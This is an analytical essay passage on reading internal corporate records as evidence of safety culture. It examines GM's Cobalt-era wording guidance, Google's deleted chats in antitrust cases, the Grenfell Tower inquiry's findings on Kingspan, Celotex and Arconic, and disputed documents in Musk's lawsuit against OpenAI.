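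The trainers also gave examples of comments from employees who drove company cars. They approved of a comment that the windshield wipers ran for three or four seconds and then stopped for seven or eight minutes. They disapproved of "Dangerous... almost caused accident" and of a driver's remark that their family now refused to ride in the car. A similar remark about family became one of the best-known messages in the Boeing case. GM's trainers had reviewed ten weeks of safety-related comments and judged that 34 percent contained inappropriate language.

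An email from 2005 shows what such advice could remove. A GM employee had hit a pothole at 45 miles per hour in a car similar to the Cobalt, and the engine had shut off. "I think this is a serious safety problem," the employee wrote to several engineers and managers, adding, "I'm thinking big recall." Three words in the first quotation are on the 2008 list. Under the guidelines, the employee could still have reported the speed, the pothole and the loss of power, which an engineer would need to know to reproduce the fault. The employee would probably have left out the correct opinion that GM should recall the car.

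The 2008 training cannot explain why engineers misclassified the stalls in 2004 and 2005, but guarded wording may already have been common by then. A former quality manager for the Cobalt told Valukas's team that GM "pushed back" when people described something as a safety issue. Motley Rice, a law firm that represents plaintiffs, alleges that GM deliberately left the word "stall" out of service bulletins in 2005 to avoid an NHTSA investigation. That claim about motive comes from an adversary, and GM did not avoid the word consistently, since it had used it in a notice to dealers that February. GM may not have been unusual. Motley Rice also cites a government audit in which NHTSA staff reported that some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" to avoid classifying an incident as a fire.

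Under the consent order, GM had to retrain its staff and expressly disavow statements that diluted the safety message. This requirement has no end date, although most of the order's terms expired after three years.

### The case for careful wording

GM's trainers justified their advice by warning that words "could be taken out of context to suggest you meant something much worse", especially in an email, where people are tempted to describe a serious risk casually. The misreadings of the Boeing pilot's joke about clowns and of Ford's rollover memo give this warning some support. An engineer who writes "deathtrap" in frustration may give a jury a false idea of what the company knew. The slides also contain advice that a safety regulator would welcome, for example to make sure that someone addresses each product risk and closes it out.

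A document of this kind had already hurt GM in court. In 1973 one of its engineers, Edward Ivey, estimated that deaths in fuel-tank fires cost the company $2.40 per car, using the same $200,000 per death as Ford's memo that year. Ivey cautioned that it was "really impossible to put a value on human life". In lawsuits over such fires, GM argued that the analysis was one junior engineer's idea and did not reflect company policy. But a GM lawyer had found the memo in 1981 and written that Ivey's documents were potentially among the most damaging the company could ever hand over. GM lost that defence when the lawyer's comment came out in a Florida court case in 1998. The next year a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.9 billion to six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu, without having heard that the driver who hit the car at 70 miles per hour was drunk. The award was later reduced to about $1.2 billion.

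The episode gave GM good reason to worry about how outsiders read its files. But the lawyer's comment did so much damage because it revealed the company's attitude to the memo, and milder adjectives would not have helped. The 2008 slides include a similar example, a memo in which a DaimlerChrysler manager warned that a survey of a possible fault could give "product liability credence to a hypothesis we have long ignored". The wording is unemotional, but the memo is damning because it records that the company had ignored the hypothesis.

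Careful wording is easiest to defend when it makes a report more precise. Engineers need words for severity as well as for measurements, because a manager with 200 reports has to know which to read first. David Friedman, then NHTSA's acting administrator, criticized GM's training on similar grounds, calling many of the words it discouraged essential.

### Reading a quiet archive

If an organization's files contain no alarming emails, it may have few serious hazards, or its staff may have learned not to write about them. Calm wording is likely in both cases, so it does little to show which is true. Similarly, a committee may keep no minutes because its members fear a lawsuit, or because the work is routine and nobody has time.

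A style guide or training manual can help a reader interpret a company's wording. A GM report from after 2008 that mentions a "condition" with "potential safety implications" may describe what another company would call a safety problem. Vaughan interpreted NASA's "acceptable risk" in a similar way, though her reading made the phrase less alarming. The slides show only what GM taught, and engineers may have ignored them. At least one engineer, DeGiorgio, used blunt language, calling his own part "the switch from hell".

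Evidence from outside the company's control is more useful. An employee of Delphi, which supplied the switch, wrote in June 2005 that the "Cobalt is blowing up in their faces", while GM's engineers were treating the stalls as an inconvenience. Customer complaints and lawsuits also described events in words that GM's staff had not chosen. Inspecting the switches settled the question that had confused investigators for years, since anyone who opened two of them could see that switches with the same part number could differ.

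A reader can also be too suspicious. If rude emails are treated as proof of a bad culture and polite ones as proof of coaching, no record can count in a company's favour. Evidence of coaching makes calm wording less reassuring, but it doesn't make calm wording a sign of a bad culture. The case that GM had a poor safety culture rests on what happened to repeated warnings about the switch, and it would hold even if the list of words to avoid had never been published.

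### Google's disappearing chats

Google long had a policy of deleting employees' chats after 24 hours unless someone clicked a "history on" button, so many messages were gone before a lawyer could ask for them. The company changed the policy in 2023, when it was already fighting several lawsuits that accused it of monopolizing markets. These antitrust cases had nothing to do with safety, but the judges had to decide how to treat a company whose most informal records were gone.

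The video game maker Epic Games and a group of states sued Google over its Play Store for Android apps. Judge James Donato found that Google had let each employee who received a notice to preserve evidence decide which chats to keep, and had not monitored those decisions. He called this a "don't ask, don't tell" policy. Google replied that it had taken reasonable steps, that the rule on lost electronic evidence "does not call for perfection", and that the plaintiffs had not been harmed. In *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google*, Edelman quotes Google's argument that nobody had explained why chats would contain anything missing from its vast collection of emails, contracts and strategy documents.

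Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Search)* collects court filings in which one Google employee explained, "We have history off so that we can speak (more) freely." Another warned colleagues to be careful about writing "anything discoverable" in a chat because its history was on. If employees moved sensitive subjects to chat because the messages would be deleted, the surviving emails are no substitute for the lost messages. But a third employee wrote that it was "easy to get carried away in chat", which supports the view that people exaggerate there. Google's opponents selected all three remarks, so the remarks don't show how common either habit was.

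In March 2023 Donato ruled that Google had intended to subvert discovery and deprive the plaintiffs of evidence, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Court Order Sanctioning Google for Destroying Evidence* (2023). Rule 37(e) requires this finding of intent for the most severe measures. NBC San Diego reported that he ordered Google to pay the lawyers' fees related to the dispute and postponed a decision on further measures. At the Epic trial that December, he told jurors that they could, but did not have to, infer that the deleted chats would have hurt Google. They found against the company, though nobody can tell how much the instruction influenced them.

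Google avoided a penalty for the deletions in two cases brought by the federal government. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the company had illegally monopolized internet search. Deccan Herald's *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence* quotes him as "taken aback" by how far Google went "to avoid creating a paper trail". He wrote that Google had trained its employees, "rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence", and he criticized its "Communicate with Care" programme, which encouraged staff to include lawyers in sensitive written exchanges. The government asked him to presume that the missing chats were unfavourable to Google, but he declined because he had found the company liable without them. BakerHostetler's *Antitrust Sanctions* (2024) notes that the subject filled three pages of the 286-page decision. Google denied mishandling evidence.

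In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema reached a similar result in a case about online advertising. She wrote that Google's "systemic disregard" of the rules against destroying evidence and its misuse of privilege "may well be sanctionable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says*. But she too had found for the government on most of its claims on the available evidence, and she imposed no sanctions. IPWatchdog's *In Latest Antitrust Blow for Google, Judge Finds Search Giant Monopolizes Certain* (2025) quotes her warning that this decision "should not be understood as condoning" Google's failure to keep chats.

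The lack of a penalty in these two cases therefore does not clear Google's record-keeping, but it does mean that neither judge had to decide what the lost chats probably contained. Even Donato's finding of intent supports only the inference that Google expected some of the messages to hurt it in a competition dispute. It does not show how the company's engineers talked about risk. The 2023 policy change also makes it harder to study Google's culture through its records. If more chats now survive, the later files may contain more careless talk than the earlier ones, even if employees talk exactly as they did before.

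## Grenfell Tower: messages whose authors were questioned in public

On 14 June 2017 a fire that began in one flat of Grenfell Tower, a high-rise block in west London, spread over the outside of the building and killed 72 people. Contractors had recently covered the tower with panels made of two thin aluminium sheets bonded to a polyethylene core. The French company Arconic Architectural Products made the panels, and their polyethylene core was the main reason the fire spread so fast. The foam insulation behind the panels, mostly from Celotex and about 5 percent from Kingspan, also helped it spread.

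The government set up a statutory inquiry with powers to compel evidence, and the inquiry's lawyers questioned employees in public about emails that some of them had written more than ten years earlier. Forkner, the Boeing pilot, never faced such questions because he chose not to testify at his trial. *The testing and marketing of key products* (Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan, 2024), a volume of the inquiry's final report, contains its findings on the manufacturers. The inquiry's three-member panel, chaired by the retired judge Sir Martin Moore-Bick, decided which records to examine. It looked closely at Kingspan, although little of the company's insulation was on the tower, because it thought Kingspan's marketing had encouraged competitors to be dishonest.

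Most of the disputed messages concern the official guidance for buildings over 18 metres tall. Builders could use insulation of "limited combustibility", a standard plastic foam never meets, or a complete wall design that had passed a large fire test, BS 8414. A pass covered only the exact combination of materials tested. A separate rating, Class 0, described how a product's surface reacted to fire. It was almost irrelevant to whether insulation was suitable for a tall building, though many people in the industry believed otherwise.

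### Kingspan: "Alls we do is lie in here"

In a private chat, Arron Chalmers of Kingspan's technical team told his colleague Peter Moss that the company's K15 insulation "Doesn't actually get class 0 when we test the whole product tho. LOL." Moss asked whether Kingspan had lied, and Chalmers wrote "Yeahhhh". According to The Irish Times' *Kingspan staff joked about safety test 'lies', Grenfell inquiry hears*, Moss then quoted a line from the sales literature, and Chalmers replied "All lies mate" and "Alls we do is lie in here".

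The inquiry's counsel, Richard Millett, put these messages to the two men's boss, Adrian Pargeter, rather than to the men themselves. Housing Today's *Kingspan staff* reported that Pargeter expressed shock and denied that the messages gave a fair insight into his department's culture. The inquiry's evidence is unusually valuable because people were questioned in public about messages they had written, but its best-known messages were not tested in this way. Chalmers might have called the last line a confession, a complaint about his job or a joke that went too far. Pargeter could only guess, and he had an obvious interest in the answer.

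Chalmers had also made a factual claim that can be checked against the test records. Kingspan had obtained its Class 0 results by testing only the foil facing of K15, fixed to a backing that would not burn. An outside testing firm had advised that the guidance could be read to permit this, but that Kingspan should test the whole product before claiming Class 0. Pargeter defended the practice as a common-sense reading of the guidance, though he accepted that it was neither conservative nor ideal. Internal documents from 2006 to early 2009 record that the board Kingspan was actually selling repeatedly failed to achieve Class 0. Chalmers was right about the tests, but the chat alone is not enough evidence for his much broader remark that lying was all they did.

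The Independent's *Grenfell Tower inquiry* wrongly stated that a Class 0 product was considered to be of limited combustibility. The two standards are different, and Kingspan's sales staff had profited from customers who confused them. Inside Housing reported that even a manager at Local Authority Building Control (LABC), a body that certified building products, made this mistake in 2014, when he told Celotex that K15 could be "termed a material of limited combustibility" because it was Class 0.

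### Kingspan's technical manager explains his emails

A wall containing Kingspan's K15 insulation passed the large fire test in 2005. The following year Kingspan changed the foam and perforated its foil facing. When a wall with the new board failed in December 2007, Ivor Meredith, who arranged the company's fire tests, described a "raging inferno" to his managers and wrote that the insulation had burnt "on its own steam". Three more walls failed in 2008. Kingspan kept selling the new board on the basis of the 2005 test.

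Philip Heath, Meredith's manager, wrote several of the most damaging emails and had to explain them. In July 2008 a sister company asked why K15 had kept burning for half an hour in its own tests. Heath and two colleagues wrote a reply professing surprise, and he then told another colleague, "I'm spinning so much I'm dizzy". At the inquiry he denied that this was effectively a boast about being less than truthful, but he later accepted that the reply had left gaps and that he had been playing for time while Kingspan developed a better product. Moore-Bick and colleagues rejected his denial because the earlier test reports showed that the surprise was false.

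In another email, Heath wrote that Wintech, a consultancy that kept questioning the use of K15 on tall buildings, could "go f#ck themselves". He forwarded the exchange to a friend, adding "imagine a fire running up this tower". He was not predicting the Grenfell fire, since he wrote this years before the tower's refurbishment and Kingspan learned only after the fire that K15 had been used there. Heath said that he had been making light of a frustrating situation. The panel replied that, even on that explanation, the emails showed a casual disregard for public safety. This seems fair, since Heath must have thought about a fire to joke about one, and he went on defending the product.

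Heath's email of March 2009 is less colourful but better evidence, because two of its recipients testified about how they understood it, which an archive seldom shows. The British Board of Agrément (BBA), whose certificates designers relied on, wanted K15's certificate to state that Kingspan had tested only one specific construction. Heath forwarded the proposal to three colleagues with the instruction "Let the file gather dust, guys". He testified that he had been concerned about marketing material already in print. Two of the recipients, Meredith and Andrew Pack, admitted that he was telling them to delay, and Meredith explained that the new wording could have limited sales. Kingspan's comments on drafts of the certificate supported their testimony.

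The report found "deeply entrenched and persistent dishonesty" at Kingspan. The main evidence is the company's long reliance on tests of products it was not selling. In July 2014 Kingspan finally passed another large test, using a trial version of K15 that it never put on the market, and cited the result to sell the standard board. Meredith admitted that this was deliberate.

### Celotex: the boards missing from the test report

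Celotex wanted a product to compete with Kingspan's K15 and gave the project to Jonathan Roper, who had joined in 2012 straight from a business degree. On 1 November 2013 he warned his manager, Paul Evans, that realistically Celotex's insulation "shouldn't be used behind most cladding panels" because in a fire "it will burn". He believed Kingspan was exploiting widespread ignorance of the rules. "Trying to do the right thing requires a complete re-education of the market," he wrote. Evans answered that he did not want just to copy a competitor, but "if we do, it will be for the right reasons".

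Evans could not remember what he had meant by "the right reasons". Roper said he had understood the phrase to mean commercial reasons, and the panel agreed. Without Roper's testimony, an outsider would probably read Evans's bland phrase more kindly. Roper was recalling a private understanding from years before, and he had an interest in showing that his superiors shared the blame. But the company's later conduct fits his account.

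Celotex's first large test, in February 2014, failed after 26 minutes when flames rose above the top of the rig. The wall passed a second test in May, after the company fitted thicker cladding and added strips of magnesium oxide board, which does not burn. Celotex placed the strips at the top of the rig and near the upper temperature sensors, beneath thinner cladding that kept the surface nearly level.

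Roper's slides for senior managers listed the magnesium oxide boards. He testified that Evans then asked for a second set "for general business use", which omitted both the boards and the failed test. Evans did not remember asking but could offer no other explanation for the second set. He insisted that he had learned of the boards only in 2017, but eventually had to accept, because of the slides, that he had known by mid-May 2014. The panel concluded that he had known before the test.

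The Building Research Establishment (BRE), which ran the test, left the boards out of its written report but included a photograph that showed them. Roper asked BRE to remove the photograph and admitted to the inquiry that he had given a false reason. BRE kept it, but Celotex gave customers a shortened report without pictures. In its brochures, Celotex called the insulation, now renamed RS5000, "acceptable for use in buildings above 18m in height". According to the small print, the result applied only to the wall as described. Because the description omitted the boards, a builder who followed it could not have copied the wall that passed.

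Philip Clark, who supervised the test for BRE, denied knowing about the boards, but his head camera recorded Roper telling him during the test that it was "a shame we put calcium silicate behind it". The boards were magnesium oxide, so someone with only the recording might think Roper meant something else. Roper explained that he used the two names interchangeably because the materials resist fire in similar ways. The camera also recorded Clark saying that a flame had died down "now that the board is there". The builder of the rig, who had no evident reason to lie, testified that nobody had told him to hide anything from BRE.

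The panel concluded from this evidence and the delivery records that Clark had known about the boards and deliberately left them out of the report. It also relied on BRE's failure to produce the delivery note for the magnesium oxide, because it thought that losing that particular note by accident would be too great a coincidence. This is the weakest part of its reasoning, since bad filing is a plausible explanation. BRE could not produce a complete file for the first test either, and some of that test's delivery notes were in the file for the second. The panel found no sign that Clark stood to gain personally, and suggested that BRE had grown too close to its clients.

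The best evidence about Celotex's culture comes from its tests of how well its products insulated, which had nothing to do with fire. From at least 2009, staff ran these tests several times a day and declared only the most favourable result. An internal memo that year described managing the data to "avoid an auditor finding evidence" of the selection. The panel cited this to show that the company had tolerated deception of outsiders long before the rigged fire test.

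### Arconic: emails whose author stayed away

Builders could rivet Arconic's panels flat to a wall or have them folded into shallow boxes, called cassettes, and hung on rails. Grenfell Tower had cassettes. In December 2004 a French laboratory tested both forms. The riveted panel achieved Class B on the European scale, but the laboratory stopped the cassette test after 850 seconds because the panel was giving off too much heat. Arconic still told customers that the product was Class B, without distinguishing between the two forms.

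In March 2010 Claude Wehrle, who handled technical support for Arconic's sales staff, told colleagues that the cassette did not reach Class B and that they had to keep this "VERY CONFIDENTIAL!!!!" A senior executive, Guy Scheidecker, replied that it "shouldn't even have been mentioned". That July, Wehrle told a colleague that it was hard to put anything in writing because Arconic was "not clean". He then wrote to a customer that the riveted panel was the worst case in a fire, which implied that the cassette was safer. After the cassette failed another test in 2011, he reported that "we can still work with national regulations who are not as restrictive".

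Wehrle gave a written statement but refused to testify, as did two colleagues. They relied on a 1968 French law that bars people from disclosing commercial or technical information for use in foreign proceedings, with a penalty of up to six months in prison. The French government told Britain in December 2020 that the law did not appear to cover the inquiry, but that only the courts could decide. The inquiry could not compel witnesses who lived in France or Germany to testify. It had the emails largely because British police had used European Investigation Orders to obtain documents from Arconic's French offices, after the company claimed the same law prevented it from handing over many of them.

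Arconic's president, Claude Schmidt, did testify, by video link and through interpreters. He agreed that Wehrle had lied to the customer and that Arconic had deliberately concealed the truth about the cassettes. A company president has little reason to admit this falsely, though he might find it convenient to blame an absent employee. He also could not say with authority what Wehrle had been thinking.

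Some questions therefore remain unanswered. Wehrle wrote in 2016 that Arconic had obtained Class B for the riveted panel by "arranging" the system to pass, and the inquiry panel never learned how. In February 2014 he told the sales staff that every version with a polyethylene core was now Class E, but nobody told the BBA, whose certificate still gave the old class. The inquiry panel did not believe this was an oversight, but could not explain why he had told the sales staff and not the BBA. The 2010 emails alone would not suggest that Wehrle later argued for withdrawing the product. In 2015 he called the polyethylene panels dangerous and urged a switch to the fire-resistant version. In January 2016, after a fire near a building clad in Arconic's panels, he wrote that the company had been lucky the wind had not changed.

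Deborah French, Arconic's British sales representative, received the February 2014 email and testified about it. She accepted that it was not an oversight that she didn't tell customers the news, but insisted that it was not deliberate either. Two months after receiving the email, she sent the outdated certificate to the firm installing Grenfell's cladding. The panel found French at fault, and Wehrle more so, but said she might have served the company's strategy without realizing it.

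Even without Wehrle's testimony, Moore-Bick and colleagues were confident in their central conclusion that Arconic had followed a "sustained and deliberate strategy" of selling the panel with a claim it knew was false. The failed tests and Schmidt's concessions support this conclusion regardless of the tone of any email.

### Candour, memory and self-defence

The Attorney General had promised that prosecutors in Britain would not use witnesses' evidence to the inquiry against them. This made it safer to admit wrongdoing, and Roper and Meredith both did so at length. But they still had reputations to protect, and both said managers had known about or directed what they did.

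The panel usually believed the witnesses who made admissions and disbelieved the managers who denied them. A truthful denial can sound just like a false one, so an innocent manager would have had little chance if the panel had judged by manner alone. In most cases, though, it could compare the testimony with records from the time. Meredith said that BRE staff had told him unofficially how badly K15 burned in the December 2007 test, although BRE's official position was that no single component could be blamed. The BRE witnesses denied that they would do such a thing. But Meredith had recorded both versions in his report the month after the test, and had emailed BRE to check that it would keep to the official version in writing.

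Documents also helped when witnesses gave wrong accounts. Gareth Mills of Kingspan said the BBA had suggested a misleading sentence in K15's certificate, but correspondence from October 2008 showed that he had proposed it himself. He may have forgotten after so many years or been protecting himself, but the inquiry could establish who wrote the sentence without knowing which.

The panel sometimes gave employees the benefit of the doubt. It accepted that many of LABC's internal emails about bonuses and winning Kingspan's business might have been jokes. It also made no finding on whether one Celotex employee had helped to plan the removal of the photograph, because there was too little evidence.

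### The companies' responses and the police files

The final report, published on 4 September 2024, blamed "systematic dishonesty" among the manufacturers for much of what went wrong, as quoted by the NZ Herald. It also criticized the BBA and LABC for incompetence. Kingspan responded that it remained committed to "providing safe and sustainable building solutions", and The Journal reported that the company was understood to dispute some points. Celotex said it had improved its process controls, quality management and approach to marketing, according to Echo Live's *What has the Grenfell report concluded about Kingspan and the construction industry?* Arconic had argued during the inquiry that designers were responsible for checking whether its panels suited a building. The panel partly agreed, but said designers could not check this without the test results that Arconic had withheld.

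The panel often decided only which account was more likely, but a criminal court would need stronger proof. On 30 September 2026 the Metropolitan Police announced that it had given prosecutors files on 54 people and 20 companies and organizations. The organizations include the housing ministry and the local council, according to Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026). The possible offences range from corporate manslaughter to fraud and misconduct in public office. Hits Radio's *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people* reports that prosecutors will decide on charges before the tenth anniversary of the fire, 14 June 2027. Because of the Attorney General's promise, prosecutors could not use a defendant's answers at the inquiry as evidence of guilt. They would have to use the emails, the test records and other people's testimony to prove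 what the defendant knew.

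## Lawsuits against OpenAI and Meta: emails, texts and a private diary

Much of the internal correspondence of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, became public because a competitor, Elon Musk, sued it in August 2024. Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it about $38 million, left its board in 2018 and launched a rival company, xAI, in 2023. The panel that examined the Grenfell manufacturers' emails, by contrast, had no stake in the building trade.

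Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever set up OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for the public's benefit. It added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Microsoft invested $13 billion over the next four years. Musk alleged that Altman, the chief executive, and Brockman, the president, had assured him that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit while planning to turn it into a business. His claims included fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of a charitable trust, which means using a gift for something other than its charitable purpose. He also accused Microsoft of helping. According to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026), he asked for as much as $134 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit arm, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and an order undoing the company's 2025 conversion to a for-profit structure.

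Briefly's *Diary entries, text messages, and late-night emails* describes the unsealing of more than 100 documents before the trial. Heath (2026), in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, put the material at thousands of pages, including parts of the depositions (sworn pre-trial interviews) of most of the main figures. More exhibits came out after the trial opened in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026.

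Musk's lawyers chose records that might prove a betrayal of OpenAI's nonprofit mission, so most of them concern money, control and corporate structure. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Safety came up anyway, partly because the founders had promised to develop AI safely and partly because of Altman's reputation. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, told jurors that the defendants could not win unless the jury believed Altman. To undermine Altman's credibility, Molo brought up November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for a few days. The jury therefore heard about disputes over safety reviews largely as evidence about Altman's honesty.

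### What the founders wrote about safety

In the earliest emails, Altman set a high standard for safety. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* lists one from June 2015 in which he wrote to Musk that "safety should be a first-class requirement". In October he proposed a Safety Board, starting with the two of them, as a "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. In November he wanted the bylaws to require the directors' consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Musk's objections were to the corporate structure.

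These emails are evidence of what Schein called stated values. Altman was writing to a man whose money he wanted and who had called AI potentially "the biggest near-term existential threat", so he had good reason to emphasize safety whatever he privately thought. The organization also did not exist yet, so he could not describe its habits. The emails are more useful as a standard for judging the company's later conduct. If the founders thought a second group should approve risky releases, it matters whether the company respected such a check when it was inconvenient.

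### The directors' reasons and Sutskever's memo

Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, said in testimony quoted by Fortune (2026) that they acted because of a pattern of behaviour "related to his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", and that there was "no one single cause". Poor candour can endanger safety if directors rely on the chief executive to tell them about risks, but Toner did not say that the board had dismissed Altman over a dangerous product.

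The main document behind the dismissal is a 52-page memo by Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director. On its first page, he accuses Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. In October 2025, Sutskever explained how he had put the memo together, in a session partly transcribed in *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*. He had already discussed Altman with the three independent directors, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, and one or all of them then asked him for supporting screenshots. Most or all of the screenshots he used came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

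The messages in the memo had already been selected before any lawyer saw them. Murati chose which ones to pass on, and Sutskever arranged them to support his existing view that the board should dismiss Altman. He had been considering this for at least a year but thought it unfeasible until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. Reuters reported from the trial that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board. The deposition suggests instead that he had long wanted a change and collected screenshots when directors asked for them. The difference matters because a year-long investigation would deserve more weight than a file assembled on request.

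OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked Sutskever how much of the memo he had checked. It claimed that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who was recounting a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, but he did not ask Lightcap about it. Murati had also told him that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman, and he did not ask Brockman either. "It didn't occur to me," he said. The memo suggested several people the directors might want to interview, but Sutskever didn't know whether they had. He thought the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced.

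One section of the memo bears directly on safety. It accuses Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought about the deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. The accusation concerned GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. He said he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, and he gave a similar answer when asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. "But back then, I thought I knew it."

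This concession makes the memo poor evidence that OpenAI skipped a safety review. It does not clear Altman, since Murati may have been right, and Sutskever said he had learned no facts that changed his view. Sutskever's doubts about second-hand evidence are sensible, but they also suited OpenAI, in which he still had a financial interest at the time of the deposition. He thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. According to Heath, he held $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares when the board dismissed Altman. Within days of the dismissal he had backed Altman's return, and he later testified that he did so to save the company from destruction.

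Other details of the deposition show how much chance can affect what a disclosed archive contains. Sutskever had sent the memo by a form of disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He had also written a memo criticizing Brockman, which his own lawyers had but Musk's side did not. Sutskever's lawyer said Musk's side had known the memo existed and never asked for it. Eddy also complained that Musk's lawyers had given Sutskever exhibits with passages already highlighted, and Molo agreed that the highlighting was not in the originals.

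### Safety reviews before release

At the trial, Molo made a broader allegation about GPT-4 Turbo than Sutskever could support. He contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. He put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk had hired as an expert on nonprofits. Piedmont Exedra reported that Schizer, assuming Molo would prove these facts, said no board could accept such conduct. His opinion is reasonable, but it does not add to the evidence that the conduct took place.

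On this point, Sutskever's memo relied on Murati, and Schizer, the expert, relied on Molo, the lawyer. Someone following the news could easily have counted the memo, Molo's allegation and Schizer's opinion as three separate sources. Murati had been in the conversation with Altman, so her own testimony and messages are much better evidence than anything based on them. A dated list of the safety board's reviews would be even better evidence.

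A second dispute concerned Microsoft's deployment of GPT-4 in India before the safety board had evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* calls this one of the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman. It is stronger evidence about safety culture than the dispute over what Kwon thought, because the dates of release and review do not depend on anyone's tone or memory. It also involved the kind of check that Altman had proposed in 2015. But Microsoft was partly responsible for the lapse, and one early release does not show how often OpenAI completed its reviews before deployment.

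Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, testified for Musk. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she conceded that in her "speculative opinion" the company's approach to safety was better than xAI's. Without comparing OpenAI with other companies, we can't easily tell whether its lapses reflect a culture peculiar to it, but a speculative opinion is weak evidence for such a comparison.

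The harshest phrase about OpenAI's culture, "toxic culture of lying", has an uncertain origin. According to KTVU's courtroom log, *Live updates*, Molo asked Altman whether he knew that McCauley had accused him of creating such a culture. Altman replied that he was not aware of it "in those words". The judge had reminded jurors that morning that lawyers' questions are not facts. McCauley certainly criticized Altman, but anyone quoting her on the culture should use her own testimony, not Molo's question.

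Some of the complaints about candour had nothing to do with safety. Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, was uneasy about a proposal to buy power from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had financial interests. Both men had disclosed those interests and did not vote. Zilis has four children with Musk, which OpenAI's lawyers could use to question her impartiality. Altman told the jury that he had not tried to deceive the board and that he regretted what he called misunderstandings.

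OpenAI's own witnesses included Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor and OpenAI director, who testified that in his experience the company had not put profit above safety, and that about 200 people there worked on safety. He joined the board in August 2024, so he could not speak from experience about the events of 2023. The headcount is also a measure of spending on safety, and doesn't show whether managers listen to the safety staff.

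Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, described a staff meeting in February 2018 at which Musk explained why he was leaving. Achiam told Musk that his plan to race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most tasks, was reckless. Musk called him a jackass. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, later gave Achiam a golden jackass trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety". Achiam holds more than $50 million of OpenAI equity, so his account of the meeting should be treated with some caution. The trophy is more persuasive because his colleagues rewarded him for raising a safety concern long before anyone could use it in court. However, it is evidence about OpenAI in 2018, and several of the company's leaders, including Amodei, have since left to start a competitor, Anthropic, which Amodei now runs.

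### A diary with no reader in mind

The most quoted record in the case is a set of personal files that Brockman kept on his computer. Musk's lawyers called them a diary, OpenAI called them a journal, and the judge mostly called them "personal files" and "electronic notes". Brockman wasn't writing to amuse a colleague, as Forkner was when he joked about MCAS, or to protect himself from a superior, so he lacked most of the reasons for performative writing. But people also use diaries to try out ideas they later reject, so a sincere entry may not describe a plan. The files mix Brockman's own thoughts with notes on what others said in meetings. When OpenAI published some pages, it printed his notes of Musk's remarks in purple so that readers could tell who was speaking.

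The important entries date from the autumn of 2017. Negotiations over a for-profit company had failed because the other founders would not give Musk control, and he had threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying with it as a nonprofit. On 6 November Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", a for-profit company with a public purpose. He then wrote, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and explained that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".

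Others tended to drop the "if" when they repeated this. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* reproduces the January 2026 ruling that sent the case to trial. Gonzalez Rogers quoted the whole sentence in her account of the facts, but in her legal analysis she wrote that Brockman could not say he was committed because this would be "a lie". By early May, The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* was reporting, without the condition, that Brockman had described his public commitment to the nonprofit mission as "a lie". It also reported that the judge had found the entries to "suggest Brockman intended to deceive". She had written that they "could be read to suggest" it, in a ruling where the law required her to read the evidence in Musk's favour.

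Another entry changed in a similar way. In the court's version, Brockman asked himself in September 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" KTVU's log has Musk's lawyer reading it aloud as an August entry: "Financially that would take me to 1-billion dollars." The change turns a question about how to become rich into a statement that a particular scheme would make him rich. The lawyer may have misread the entry, or the reporter may have misheard it. Either way, people who followed the trial through the log read a more incriminating sentence than the one Brockman wrote.

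OpenAI responded to Musk's excerpts on 16 January with *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which quotes longer passages from the same pages. In its version, the sentence about lying is immediately followed by what the founders should tell Musk instead: "statement must be, right now we have these concerns". They would then see how fundraising went. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to show commitment by giving him two more board seats, agreeing to stay for a time and promising not to recruit OpenAI's staff if they left. They never accepted because they thought it would be deceptive to do so and then form a company without him. Zilis, who passed messages between the two sides, conceded on the stand that she knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

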